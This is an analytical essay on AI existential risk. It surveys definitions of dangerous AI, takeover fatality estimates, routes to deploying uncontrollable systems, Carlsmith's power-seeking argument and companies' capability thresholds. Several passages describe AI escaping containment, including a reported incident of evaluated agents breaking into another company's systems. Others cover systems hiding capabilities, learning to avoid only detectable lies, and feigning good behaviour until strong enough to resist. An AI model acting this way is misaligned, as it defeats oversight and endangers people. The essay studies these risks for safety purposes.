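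The team did find that industrial greenhouse gases could heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. Some of these gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. Vermeer insists that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

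This is a serious objection to the idea of extinction as a side effect, but two of those requirements largely disappear if the system is already prepotent. It doesn't have to hide from people who can't stop it, and it probably doesn't need their help. It might not need the objective either, since a self-expanding chemical industry that released the same gases as waste would make the Earth just as hot. The objection is still right that the change has to be extreme, because ordinary warming or war would leave some people alive.

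Ryan Greenblatt goes through the side-effect case in more detail in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power. If they do not care at all whether people live, he expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would be very cheap. It would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight motivation to spare people could be enough. (It might not be a pleasant life. Greenblatt mentions a shelter on an Earth with boiled oceans.)

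He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the systems would have this motivation, and about a 20 percent chance that it would still fail to save people, for example because several systems were racing each other to expand. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that slight concern exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger concern, killing during the takeover and systems that actively want people dead, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction, with half of all people dying in expectation. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent in the same multiplication gives 12 percent instead of 70, so the estimate depends mostly on one guess about motivation.

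*John Clark Levin's Shortform* objects that people would fight back instead of passively letting industrial growth kill them. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance can't stop a system that is already prepotent, but it might give an otherwise indifferent system a reason to get rid of people.

Greenblatt's argument weakens the third premise more than the first two. Critch and Krueger suggest that keeping the Earth survivable might take "great care and coordination", with limits that the system enforces permanently. If Greenblatt is right, a system could keep humans alive while giving up almost nothing, so even slight success in training it to care about people might be enough. This would not protect people if training produced no concern for them at all.

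### Accidents in a system that nobody can switch off

Even a well-designed system has to stay safe for as long as it runs. Critch and Krueger contrast two bodies of research on whether organizations can manage this. Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents* holds that catastrophic failures are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways operators don't foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, the theory would predict a catastrophe by default.

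People often use the theory to explain the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators made important decisions based on a false picture of the reactor. Their training had covered expected faults, but not this combination. Barkett and colleagues add that staff had become used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, so the plant's organization was to blame as well as its complexity.

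Research on *high-reliability organizations* is more encouraging. Critch and Krueger read it as suggesting that people can run well-managed hazardous systems for decades without incident. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites nuclear plants and air traffic control centers, and attributes their record to habits such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. Nuclear power is therefore cited on both sides. The two theories may be compatible, since good management can make accidents rare without making them impossible.

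Making fatal failure rare is not enough if nobody can ever switch the system off, because the risk accumulates. If the chance of fatal failure were 0.1 percent each year, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium. Raising the chance of surviving a millennium to 90 percent would require cutting the yearly risk to about 0.01 percent. Reliable organizations also learn from near misses, and they can ground planes or shut down a reactor while they work out what went wrong. Nobody could pause a system that can't be switched off to investigate it in the same way.

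A record without accidents can also make people less careful. Barkett and colleagues recount that before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's O-ring seals, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Several peaceful decades under a prepotent system might have the same effect.

Critch and Krueger don't claim to know which theory is right. They say that the chance of surviving a prepotent system depends on how much effort humanity makes, and that estimating it is beyond the scope of their report. They also say that without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is hard to tell how much risk a particular system poses or how much further safety work would reduce that risk. So "probably unsurvivable" describes what they expect without such effort, and they don't give a numerical probability. They think trying to survive such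 a system would be an unnecessary risk in any case, since people could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

### Losing control and surviving

Critch and Krueger use "existential risk" in a narrow sense that excludes futures in which a prepotent system keeps everyone alive. By Greenblatt's estimates, some people would survive three in four takeovers, so counting only extinctions would miss most of the cases in which humanity lost all its power. Redwood Research also says in its notes that the future after such a takeover would probably be much less good, even without extinction.

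Surveys often combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a figure above 10 percent. The answers do not show how many of them had extinction in mind rather than disempowerment that humans would survive.

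People disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports one view that it is, whatever happens next. The more common view is that it is a hazard, a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. A passenger in a car with failed brakes is in a hazardous state even if the road turns out to be flat. On this view, a prepotent system that never hurt anyone would not have been a catastrophe, though it would have been a terrible risk.

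Under Bostrom's and Ord's broader definitions, whether a prepotent system causes an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential is lost. If people could still steer the system toward the kinds of society they want, they might keep most of what they value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. That should count as an existential catastrophe if self-government is a large part of what makes the human future worth having. Someone who cares only about health and happiness could reasonably disagree.

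Some people deny that even human extinction has to be a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments behind opinions about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that machines could carry Earth-origin life beyond the Earth even if biological humans died. Bostrom's definition leaves some room for this view, since it doesn't require the intelligent life to be human. But an intelligent successor might not preserve anything people value, and the human deaths would still be a loss.

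### Five routes to deployment

Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so we need to explain how someone could end up deploying an unsurvivable system. Critch and Krueger sort the possibilities with a decision tree of questions about the developers. The questions come in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines how a case is classified.

| Question about the developers | Route if the answer is yes | What would help to avoid it |
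|---|---|---|
| Was no single team primarily responsible? | Uncoordinated development | Assessing what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| Did the team fail to see that the system was or would become prepotent? | Unrecognized prepotence | A scientific theory of when systems are prepotent |
| Did it fail to see that the system was or would become unsurvivable? | Unrecognized misalignment | A rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment |
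| Did deployment happen without its permission? | Involuntary deployment | Ways for developers to prevent harmful uses of their inventions |
| None of the above | Voluntary deployment | Keeping powerful AI out of the hands of misguided people |

Uncoordinated development fits the fragility argument best, because no one can make the deliberate effort described in the third premise. Critch and Krueger write of "AI pollution", individually harmless pieces of technology that build up into an unsurvivable system. Some members of each team might foresee this and still continue with their own product, much as countries continue to emit carbon dioxide.

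A single team can miss prepotence if it never checks for it or if its check is wrong, possibly because the system hid what it could do. It can also miss a change after release. The software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes is a small-scale parallel. According to Barkett and colleagues, it began as a minor feature for rare situations, and Boeing then expanded its authority in steps, judging each step acceptable. Unrecognized prepotence also makes misalignment more likely, because a team that expects people to be able to stop its system will plan its safety work on that assumption, and the work may be useless if the assumption is wrong.

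Developers on the third route know or suspect that their system is prepotent. They intend it to improve the world permanently, but they overestimate how well they have aligned it. They may have worked hard on safety, so "absent any effort" doesn't describe them. The fragility argument doesn't establish how likely they are to fail, because that depends on how much effort alignment requires.

Involuntary deployment can happen even when the developers understand the danger. A team might be studying a system it believes to be unsurvivable when someone releases it by mistake, hackers steal the code, or an army seizes it. The system might also acquire its own deployment as a goal and escape. A much weaker version of that last case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents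 weren't prepotent, but OpenAI had not authorized them to leave containment.

People could voluntarily deploy such a system without wanting human extinction. Critch and Krueger imagine deployment by people who are indifferent to humanity, or by a military or terrorist group that wrongly expects to control the system and use it to threaten its enemies. They also imagine well-meaning developers who deploy it because of a confusing moral argument, perhaps one that an AI system produced.

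The tree covers every case because its last branch includes all those left over, but the branches aren't always easy to tell apart. If a company obeys a government order to deploy a system it believes to be deadly, classifying the case requires deciding whether the company's permission was voluntary. The order of the questions also affects the classification. If thieves steal and deploy a system that its makers wrongly thought people could stop, the case counts as unrecognized prepotence rather than theft, even though better security would have prevented the deployment. Competition between developers makes most of the routes more likely because rushed teams have less time for testing and security.

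## Other definitions of dangerously capable AI

Developers can avoid most of these routes only if they recognize a dangerous system before anyone deploys it. The concept of prepotence helps little with this, because it depends on what humanity could do to stop the system after deployment. Other writers define dangerous capability differently. Some use abilities that a laboratory might be able to measure, and others use events such as an economic revolution or the loss of the last good chance to prevent a disaster. These writers had different purposes for their definitions, which helps explain why they disagree about particular systems.

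### Superintelligence and strategic advantage

Bostrom's superintelligence would be far better than people in practically every field. Setting the threshold this high makes the argument for danger much simpler, because nobody has to work out which abilities a world takeover would require. A superintelligence has them all by assumption. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from disjunctive scenarios*, agrees that people should prepare for this extreme case as long as it is plausible. But he shares Critch and Krueger's concern about systems with only some of a superintelligence's abilities, such as a "dumb" AI that has only those needed for a takeover.

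He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities*, and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He also uses the idea to answer people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that an AI system only has to be superhuman in the dimensions that matter for gaining power or doing damage.

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a position that a superintelligence might achieve, in which its technology and other assets would let it dominate the world completely. Whether an AI is in this position depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might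 also have to be safe from future attacks. An AI that wiped out both civilization and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

Partly for this reason, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) uses a weaker concept, the *major strategic advantage*. An AI has one if it can pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which Sotala takes to mean serious harm to people worldwide and at least ten million deaths. He also doubts that an AI would always wait until it was sure to win. Suppose that two AI systems could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Each risks the other moving first, so it may be better off acting early, even with a poor chance of success. A failed attempt might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

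A failed takeover like this would not be an existential catastrophe, but Sotala thinks it could lead to one, because damaged institutions would be less able to plan ahead or contain the next system. His threshold is useful for preventing large disasters in general, but it is too low for existential risk, since humanity has recovered from wars that killed more than ten million people.

### Transformative AI and the automation of work

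Karnofsky worked for a grantmaker that wanted to know how important AI might be, and he asked whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He wasn't trying to define danger, and his 2016 post leaves the discussion of risks for later. His detailed definition of transformative AI has two criteria besides the one about doing the work of human scientists. A system can qualify by performing the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, at about the cost of employing people. An AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, can also qualify by driving the transformation itself.

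Karnofsky deliberately made this definition less demanding than superintelligence or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. He thought an AI system might transform the world by being better than humans in only a few fields. He also wanted to avoid questions about whether such a system would be conscious or have emotions.

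Others have adapted the term. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, treats AI as transformative if its widespread use would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* instead requires "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This definition is closer to prepotence, but it seems to require a smaller change, since the smartphone arguably meets it. Muehlhauser suspects that some of the confusion about the original definition comes from popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar.

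*Human-level AI* is vaguer still. It can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, or one that can do whatever a given person can do, though people rarely specify whether that person is average or exceptional. The most precise version is that unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who survey experts like this version because it doesn't require a measure of intelligence, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In results from 2017, experts gave a median chance of over 30 or over 50 percent, depending on the question format, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply by 2066. They gave only 3 or 10 percent to the "full automation of labor" by then.

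Full automation is probably too high a threshold for danger. An AI system could be able to take over a country without being better than every human at jobs such as hairdressing. But a world that had reached full automation would be precarious, because people could no longer resist by going on strike.

### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power people would have to take seriously. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, the same grantmaker as Karnofsky. His *APS systems* have three properties:

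- Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world.

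A system can have advanced capabilities without being general, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the text to further some objective of its own. The game-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A strategically aware system could judge about as well as a human what would happen if it acquired more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, lists as a related precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

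Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness because a system that can plan, and that understands that power helps with almost any objective, has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup, as a power-seeking AI system would. If a system doesn't seek power, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the harm before it became existential. Critch and Krueger disagree with him here, since they designed their definition not to depend on agency.

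### Six premises and about 5 percent

The definition begins an argument that APS systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so that he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
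| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
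| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thinks the incentives are probably strong because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many tasks. His main doubt is that collections of specialized systems might do the same work without those capabilities. He is less confident that safe systems will be much harder to build, because selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He also expects smaller failures to come before any trillion-dollar one, so the fourth premise holds only if people don't respond to them well enough. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he stresses that disempowering everyone would be a very large step beyond that.

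The final 5 percent is a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, partly with his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit the premises exactly. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

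Splitting an argument into many premises can also make the conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Multiplied together, these also come to about 5 percent. But he had tried to make his numbers consistent across versions, so the similar result is only weak evidence that he avoided the bias.

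In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't account for all of that increase, because his other original figures would give only about 8 percent even if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070. He must also have become more worried about one of the later premises or a scenario outside them.

### Why a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient is hard to find

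Carlsmith writes that he has not yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for risk, and he doubts that one exists. He chose to err on the side of a necessary condition, so his APS threshold includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. For example, a system that plans, understands power, and hacks slightly better than the best human would qualify even if ordinary security could contain it.

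That is a sensible choice for his purpose, because the later premises remove the false alarms. If he had used full automation as his threshold, the first premise would have been less likely, but some of the later premises would have been more likely because the systems that met it would have been more dangerous. The overall probability might have hardly changed. A regulator who had to stop deployment as soon as a system crossed the threshold he chose would have no later premises to rely on, and would stop many harmless systems.

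Critch and Krueger instead look for the smallest sets of abilities that could be sufficient. Their "technological autonomy" is much more demanding than Carlsmith's "advanced capabilities" because it requires a system to outperform the world's best experts working together. Carlsmith notes that a system can beat the best individual workers by a wide margin and still lose to the best human organizations with the best technology. Many of the systems people will have to make decisions about probably lie between these two thresholds.

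His doubt that anyone can close this gap seems justified. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on the system's access to money and machines, on how many copies are running and on who opposes it. A threshold based only on ability will therefore be too low in some circumstances and too high in others. The definition could include these factors, but then, as with prepotence, testing the model wouldn't be enough to determine whether it meets the definition.

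### Strategic skill and the point of no return

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, recommends focusing on *strategically superhuman agents*, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of successful chief executives, generals and statesmen: predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions and adjusting plans over years. Such an agent wouldn't need every other skill. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, it could pay someone to do it. The definition is meant to be more specific than terms such as AGI, which leave open which abilities matter.

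One commenter objected that an agent running on a laptop with hardly any money would not be a threat, however good its strategy. The reply was that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the definition concerns what an agent can accomplish in its actual situation. Another commenter pointed out that people will also improve, partly by using AI, so the threshold might keep rising and AI might never reach it. The essay's writer agreed that this was possible in principle but didn't count on it, since AI systems could use most of the same aids, possibly excepting brain implants.

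The essay also claims that AI will pose no existential risk until there are agents with at least human-level strategic ability. Like Carlsmith's necessary condition, this one is doubtful because a system might cause a catastrophe without any strategy.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo sets the threshold at the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than at a specific AI ability. He chooses this point because he is interested in how much time people have left to act. It could come when someone deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training or even years earlier. Despite the name, he expects people to lose influence gradually over an extended period.

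Kokotajlo mainly argues that economic growth is a poor guide to when this will happen. Automating the world economy takes cheap AI, new factories and years of construction. Advising a political faction might take only one very capable system, which could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. He cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas directly and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

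The AI systems involved don't have to be agents. In one of his scenarios, a company or government that dismisses AI risk uses its latest AI tools to win the argument against its critics. In another, persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problem. The point-of-no-return definition also covers a case that prepotence misses: a system that people could stop but never will. Its disadvantage is that people might recognize the point only after passing it.

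### Comparing the definitions

| Term | Capability or effect | Must it be an agent? | Must it be general? | One system or many | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepotent AI | Effect, relative to what humanity can do | No | No | Either | People can neither stop nor reverse the change |
| Superintelligence | Capability | Not by definition | Yes, in nearly every field | Usually one intellect | Not considered |
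| Decisive strategic advantage | Position, including resources | Yes | No | Usually one | Not stated, but complete domination would be hard to undo |
| Major strategic advantage | Position, including resources | Usually | No | Either | Civilization may recover |
| Transformative AI | Effect in the short definition, mostly capability in the long one | No | No | Either | Not considered in Karnofsky's version |
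| Human-level AI (full automation) | Capability and cost | No | Yes, in roughly every task | Either | Not considered |
| APS system | Capability, planning and knowledge | Yes | No, some powerful tasks are enough | Either | Not considered until the fifth premise |
| Strategically superhuman agent | Capability in a given situation | Yes | Across strategic skills | An agent, possibly with many parts | Not considered |
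| Point of no return | Effect on people's influence | No | No | Either | People have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk |

Four imaginary systems bring out the disagreements.

**Narrow self-replicators** are machines that build copies of themselves from common materials and spread too fast for anyone to stop, but can't plan or talk. They are prepotent and transformative, and humanity has passed the point of no return. They could kill ten million people, so they have a major strategic advantage if something without goals can have one. But they are not superintelligent, human-level, APS or strategically superhuman. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and other replicators are more like a power-seeking AI than ordinary accidents are, but he says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. His view that people could contain a system that doesn't seek power is plausible for slow replicators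 but fails for ones this fast, so existential risk doesn't strictly require an APS system. Still, nobody knows how to build such machines, and an APS system might be the most likely to invent them.

**A question-answering system with superhuman science.** This system only answers questions, but its answers are better than any scientist's. It isn't a superintelligence, because it may be very bad at politics. It could well be transformative, since Karnofsky mentions AI that generates hypotheses and designs experiments. Whether it is an APS system depends on how it produces its answers. Carlsmith says that a system limited to answering questions can still be an agent, but only if it chooses its answers to promote its objectives. Two systems could therefore give identical answers in every test even if only one was an APS system. People could stop asking questions, so it probably isn't prepotent,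 but its owners might use the answers to gain a decisive advantage.

**A million copies of a human-level planner** are not obviously a superintelligence, even together, since large companies and armies already employ a million people without becoming superhuman at everything. But Carlsmith suggests that copies of a system may share information much more effectively than groups of humans do. With better coordination, the copies might together outperform the best humans at hacking or research and qualify as an APS system, even though an evaluator who tested a single copy would find nothing exceptional. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. At that price, a million copies would cost $10 billion an hour, which is too much for almost any purpose, and they would not count as full automation because human workers would be cheaper.

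In a network of specialized business systems, one system might set prices, another order parts and others run the warehouses, without anyone having designed the network to pursue a goal. These systems would be transformative if they did more than half of the world's paid work. They would be prepotent only if a united humanity couldn't shut them down, but the point of no return might come sooner if businesses and governments depended on them too much to try. Each system fails the APS test, though Carlsmith leaves open whether specialized systems might plan in combination. Sotala describes a similar gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one function after another because it is profitable, until AI systems make all the decisions without having had to outwit anyone.

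Agency-based definitions handle the replicator and the business network poorly, but they better explain why an AI system would be harder to stop than a chemical spill, and they give researchers something to look for inside a model. Effect-based definitions cover all the ways of losing control but don't help much in identifying which current systems might be close to the threshold. It makes sense to use effects to define what people are trying to prevent and capabilities to decide which systems to examine.

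### The dangerous level depends on the world's defenses

Sotala argues that how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. An AI's position may also matter more than its ability, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

Carlsmith argues that an AI system seeking power may be an excellent hacker by the standards of 2021, but it will have to break through the defenses of its own time, which may include other AI systems. People will also have better ways to detect and constrain bad behavior. He therefore expects even very capable systems to face real limits, and he thinks gaining power will be difficult for a system that seeks it.

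The world can also become easier to attack while the AI stays the same. Carlsmith notes that it would be much easier for a misaligned system to take control of automated factories, vehicles and weapons than of equipment that needs human workers. A model that is harmless while people operate this equipment might therefore become dangerous as more of it is automated.

One reader of Sotala's post realized that preventing pandemics might also reduce the risk from AI, because a hostile system could use a pathogen as its weapon. But vaccines take time to make, security updates take time to install on every computer, and an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed. Defenses against known weapons may also do little against a technology that an AI system invents.

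### Sudden danger from gradual progress

Safety often depends on whether an AI system can beat its opponents, and that can change much faster than the system's underlying skill. The danger may therefore grow suddenly even if AI systems improve steadily.

Chess ratings are a good example. If an engine's rating is *D* points higher than a person's, its expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

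1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Suppose the engine gains 50 rating points a year. A year's progress raises its expected score by only about 1 percentage point, from 3 to 4 percent, when it is 600 rating points behind, but by about 7 percentage points when the two are evenly matched. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no change for years, and then see the engine go quickly from losing most games to winning most of them.

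The change can be sharper if a takeover requires several abilities at once. For example, a system might have to escape from its developers, avoid detection, persuade people to help it and design a weapon. If it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and the chances are independent, its overall chance is about 6 percent. At 90 percent per step, it is about 66 percent. The system becomes more than ten times as likely to succeed overall, even though its chance at each step has less than doubled.

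Carlsmith gives another reason danger might seem to appear suddenly. A system that understands the benefits of seeking power may also understand the consequences of getting caught, because both require similar knowledge. There might then be little or no time when systems are ambitious enough to misbehave and naive enough to do it openly. Training can make this worse, because developers who penalize a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect.

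There are two good objections to this picture. First, steady improvement in chess leads to a fast change only if the improvement is fast. At 50 points a year, the engine takes about 15 years to go from an expected score of 10 percent to one of 90 percent, which leaves a long time to prepare. Second, the formula depends on the difference between the two sides' ratings, so if the defenders also gain 50 points a year, the odds don't change. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* expects strategic AI agents to have only a limited advantage at first because the people opposing them will be using other AI.

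Multiplying the abilities also assumes that they improve together. Kokotajlo considers both the case where they do and the case where they don't. If the important skills are closely related, AI might go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything. If they aren't, some might arrive years before others, and people could study a very persuasive system that still couldn't design weapons. That would help, but by the time the last ability arrived, all the others might already be strong.

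Winning a contest of skill also doesn't guarantee control of the world. Carlsmith points out that research can require laboratories and physical experiments, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. A system that suddenly became able to outthink its developers might still need years to acquire the resources for a takeover, and large projects are hard to hide.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that if progress is gradual and AI systems tend to develop harmful goals, people should see signs of this well before the failures become catastrophic. He adds that people presumably won't keep building systems that fail so alarmingly. Carlsmith agrees that early failures, which he calls *warning shots*, would be valuable evidence, and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans. After several nuclear accidents, for instance, the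 United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power.

But people can notice a problem and still fail to solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued. Some developers may also accept a risk that others refuse, which puts pressure on the cautious ones to follow. Garfinkel's argument is strongest for visible failures that cost the developer money. It is much less reassuring about a system that pretends to behave well until it is strong enough to stop, because the warnings might become rarer as the danger grew.

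## Thresholds in company frameworks and law

Warning signs help only if people have decided in advance how to respond. AI companies have therefore published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie capability thresholds to required safeguards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and by 2025 twelve companies had one. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks, so it matters how companies choose the thresholds.

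### Deriving a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons shows fairly clearly how a developer can derive a rule from a feared outcome.

1. Name the outcome. Anthropic has in mind an attack at least as damaging as COVID-19.
2. Trace the pathways to it. A group would have to design an agent, check that it works, put it into a form that spreads and release it.
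3. Find the ability that opens a pathway. Anthropic thinks the main barrier is expertise, which perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have. A model that could stand in for one of them would remove the barrier for a well-funded team.
4. Set a test. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a plague, so testers need a harmless task that is about as difficult.
5. Attach a safeguard, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

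The third step depends most on judgment. If spreading the biological agent is the hardest part of an attack, a model that helps only with design adds little danger, and a developer that sets its threshold on design is guarding against the wrong ability. Biologists can draw on past weapons programs to argue about which part is hardest. There are no past cases of losing control over AI, and people disagree about what the pathway looks like.

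### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could state how much risk is too much instead of looking for particular abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use them routinely. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

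A hypothetical example shows how to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose 200 groups attempt a biological attack each year. Each has a 1 percent chance of finding the expertise, then a 1 percent chance of producing the agent, then a 10 percent chance of releasing it effectively, so each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Suppose also that society will accept an AI model that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. Each group's chance of success can then rise by 1 in 200,000. If the model helps only with expertise, it can raise the chance of finding it from 1 percent to 1.5 percent without exceeding the limit.

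A model that raised that chance to 50 percent would add about 9 percentage points to the yearly risk. Its developer could stay within the limit only if safeguards kept the model from helping about 99 groups in 100. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, and if there were 2,000 instead of 200, the safeguards would have to keep it from helping 999 in 1,000.

Testing for such a threshold would also be hard. Researchers would need about 7,700 volunteers who used the model and another 7,700 who didn't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1 percent and 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

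Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to use risk thresholds anyway. A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it says so, and a stated limit makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever the model did was acceptable. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different kinds of risk and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most, and they don't commit anyone to particular safeguards before people know which ones work.

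However, estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting a risk threshold also requires weighing harms against benefits, which is a political question. Because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

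This compromise is sensible for existential risk too, although the first step is much harder because there is no record of past cases. Publishing a company's estimate would still be useful, because outsiders could see which assumptions it depends on. Companies have mostly not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

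### Karnofsky's tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) notes that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He doesn't blame them, since thorough research might have taken years, but he wants to start a discussion of where the thresholds should be. He calls them *tripwires* and uses them in if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development.

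A good tripwire has to be connected to a plausible threat, and the ability should be one that might appear fairly soon. The threat should also require safeguards that are hard to build, because if an easy fix is available, the developer can apply it now and doesn't need a commitment. The damage has to be very large even after society has had a chance to respond. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is excellent at fraud. Early cases might lead banks to improve their defenses, partly with the same AI, before the losses became too large. He looks for a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion.

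He proposes six tripwires:

- advising a nonexpert on how to make and release a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state program
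- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating or greatly accelerating research on AI itself

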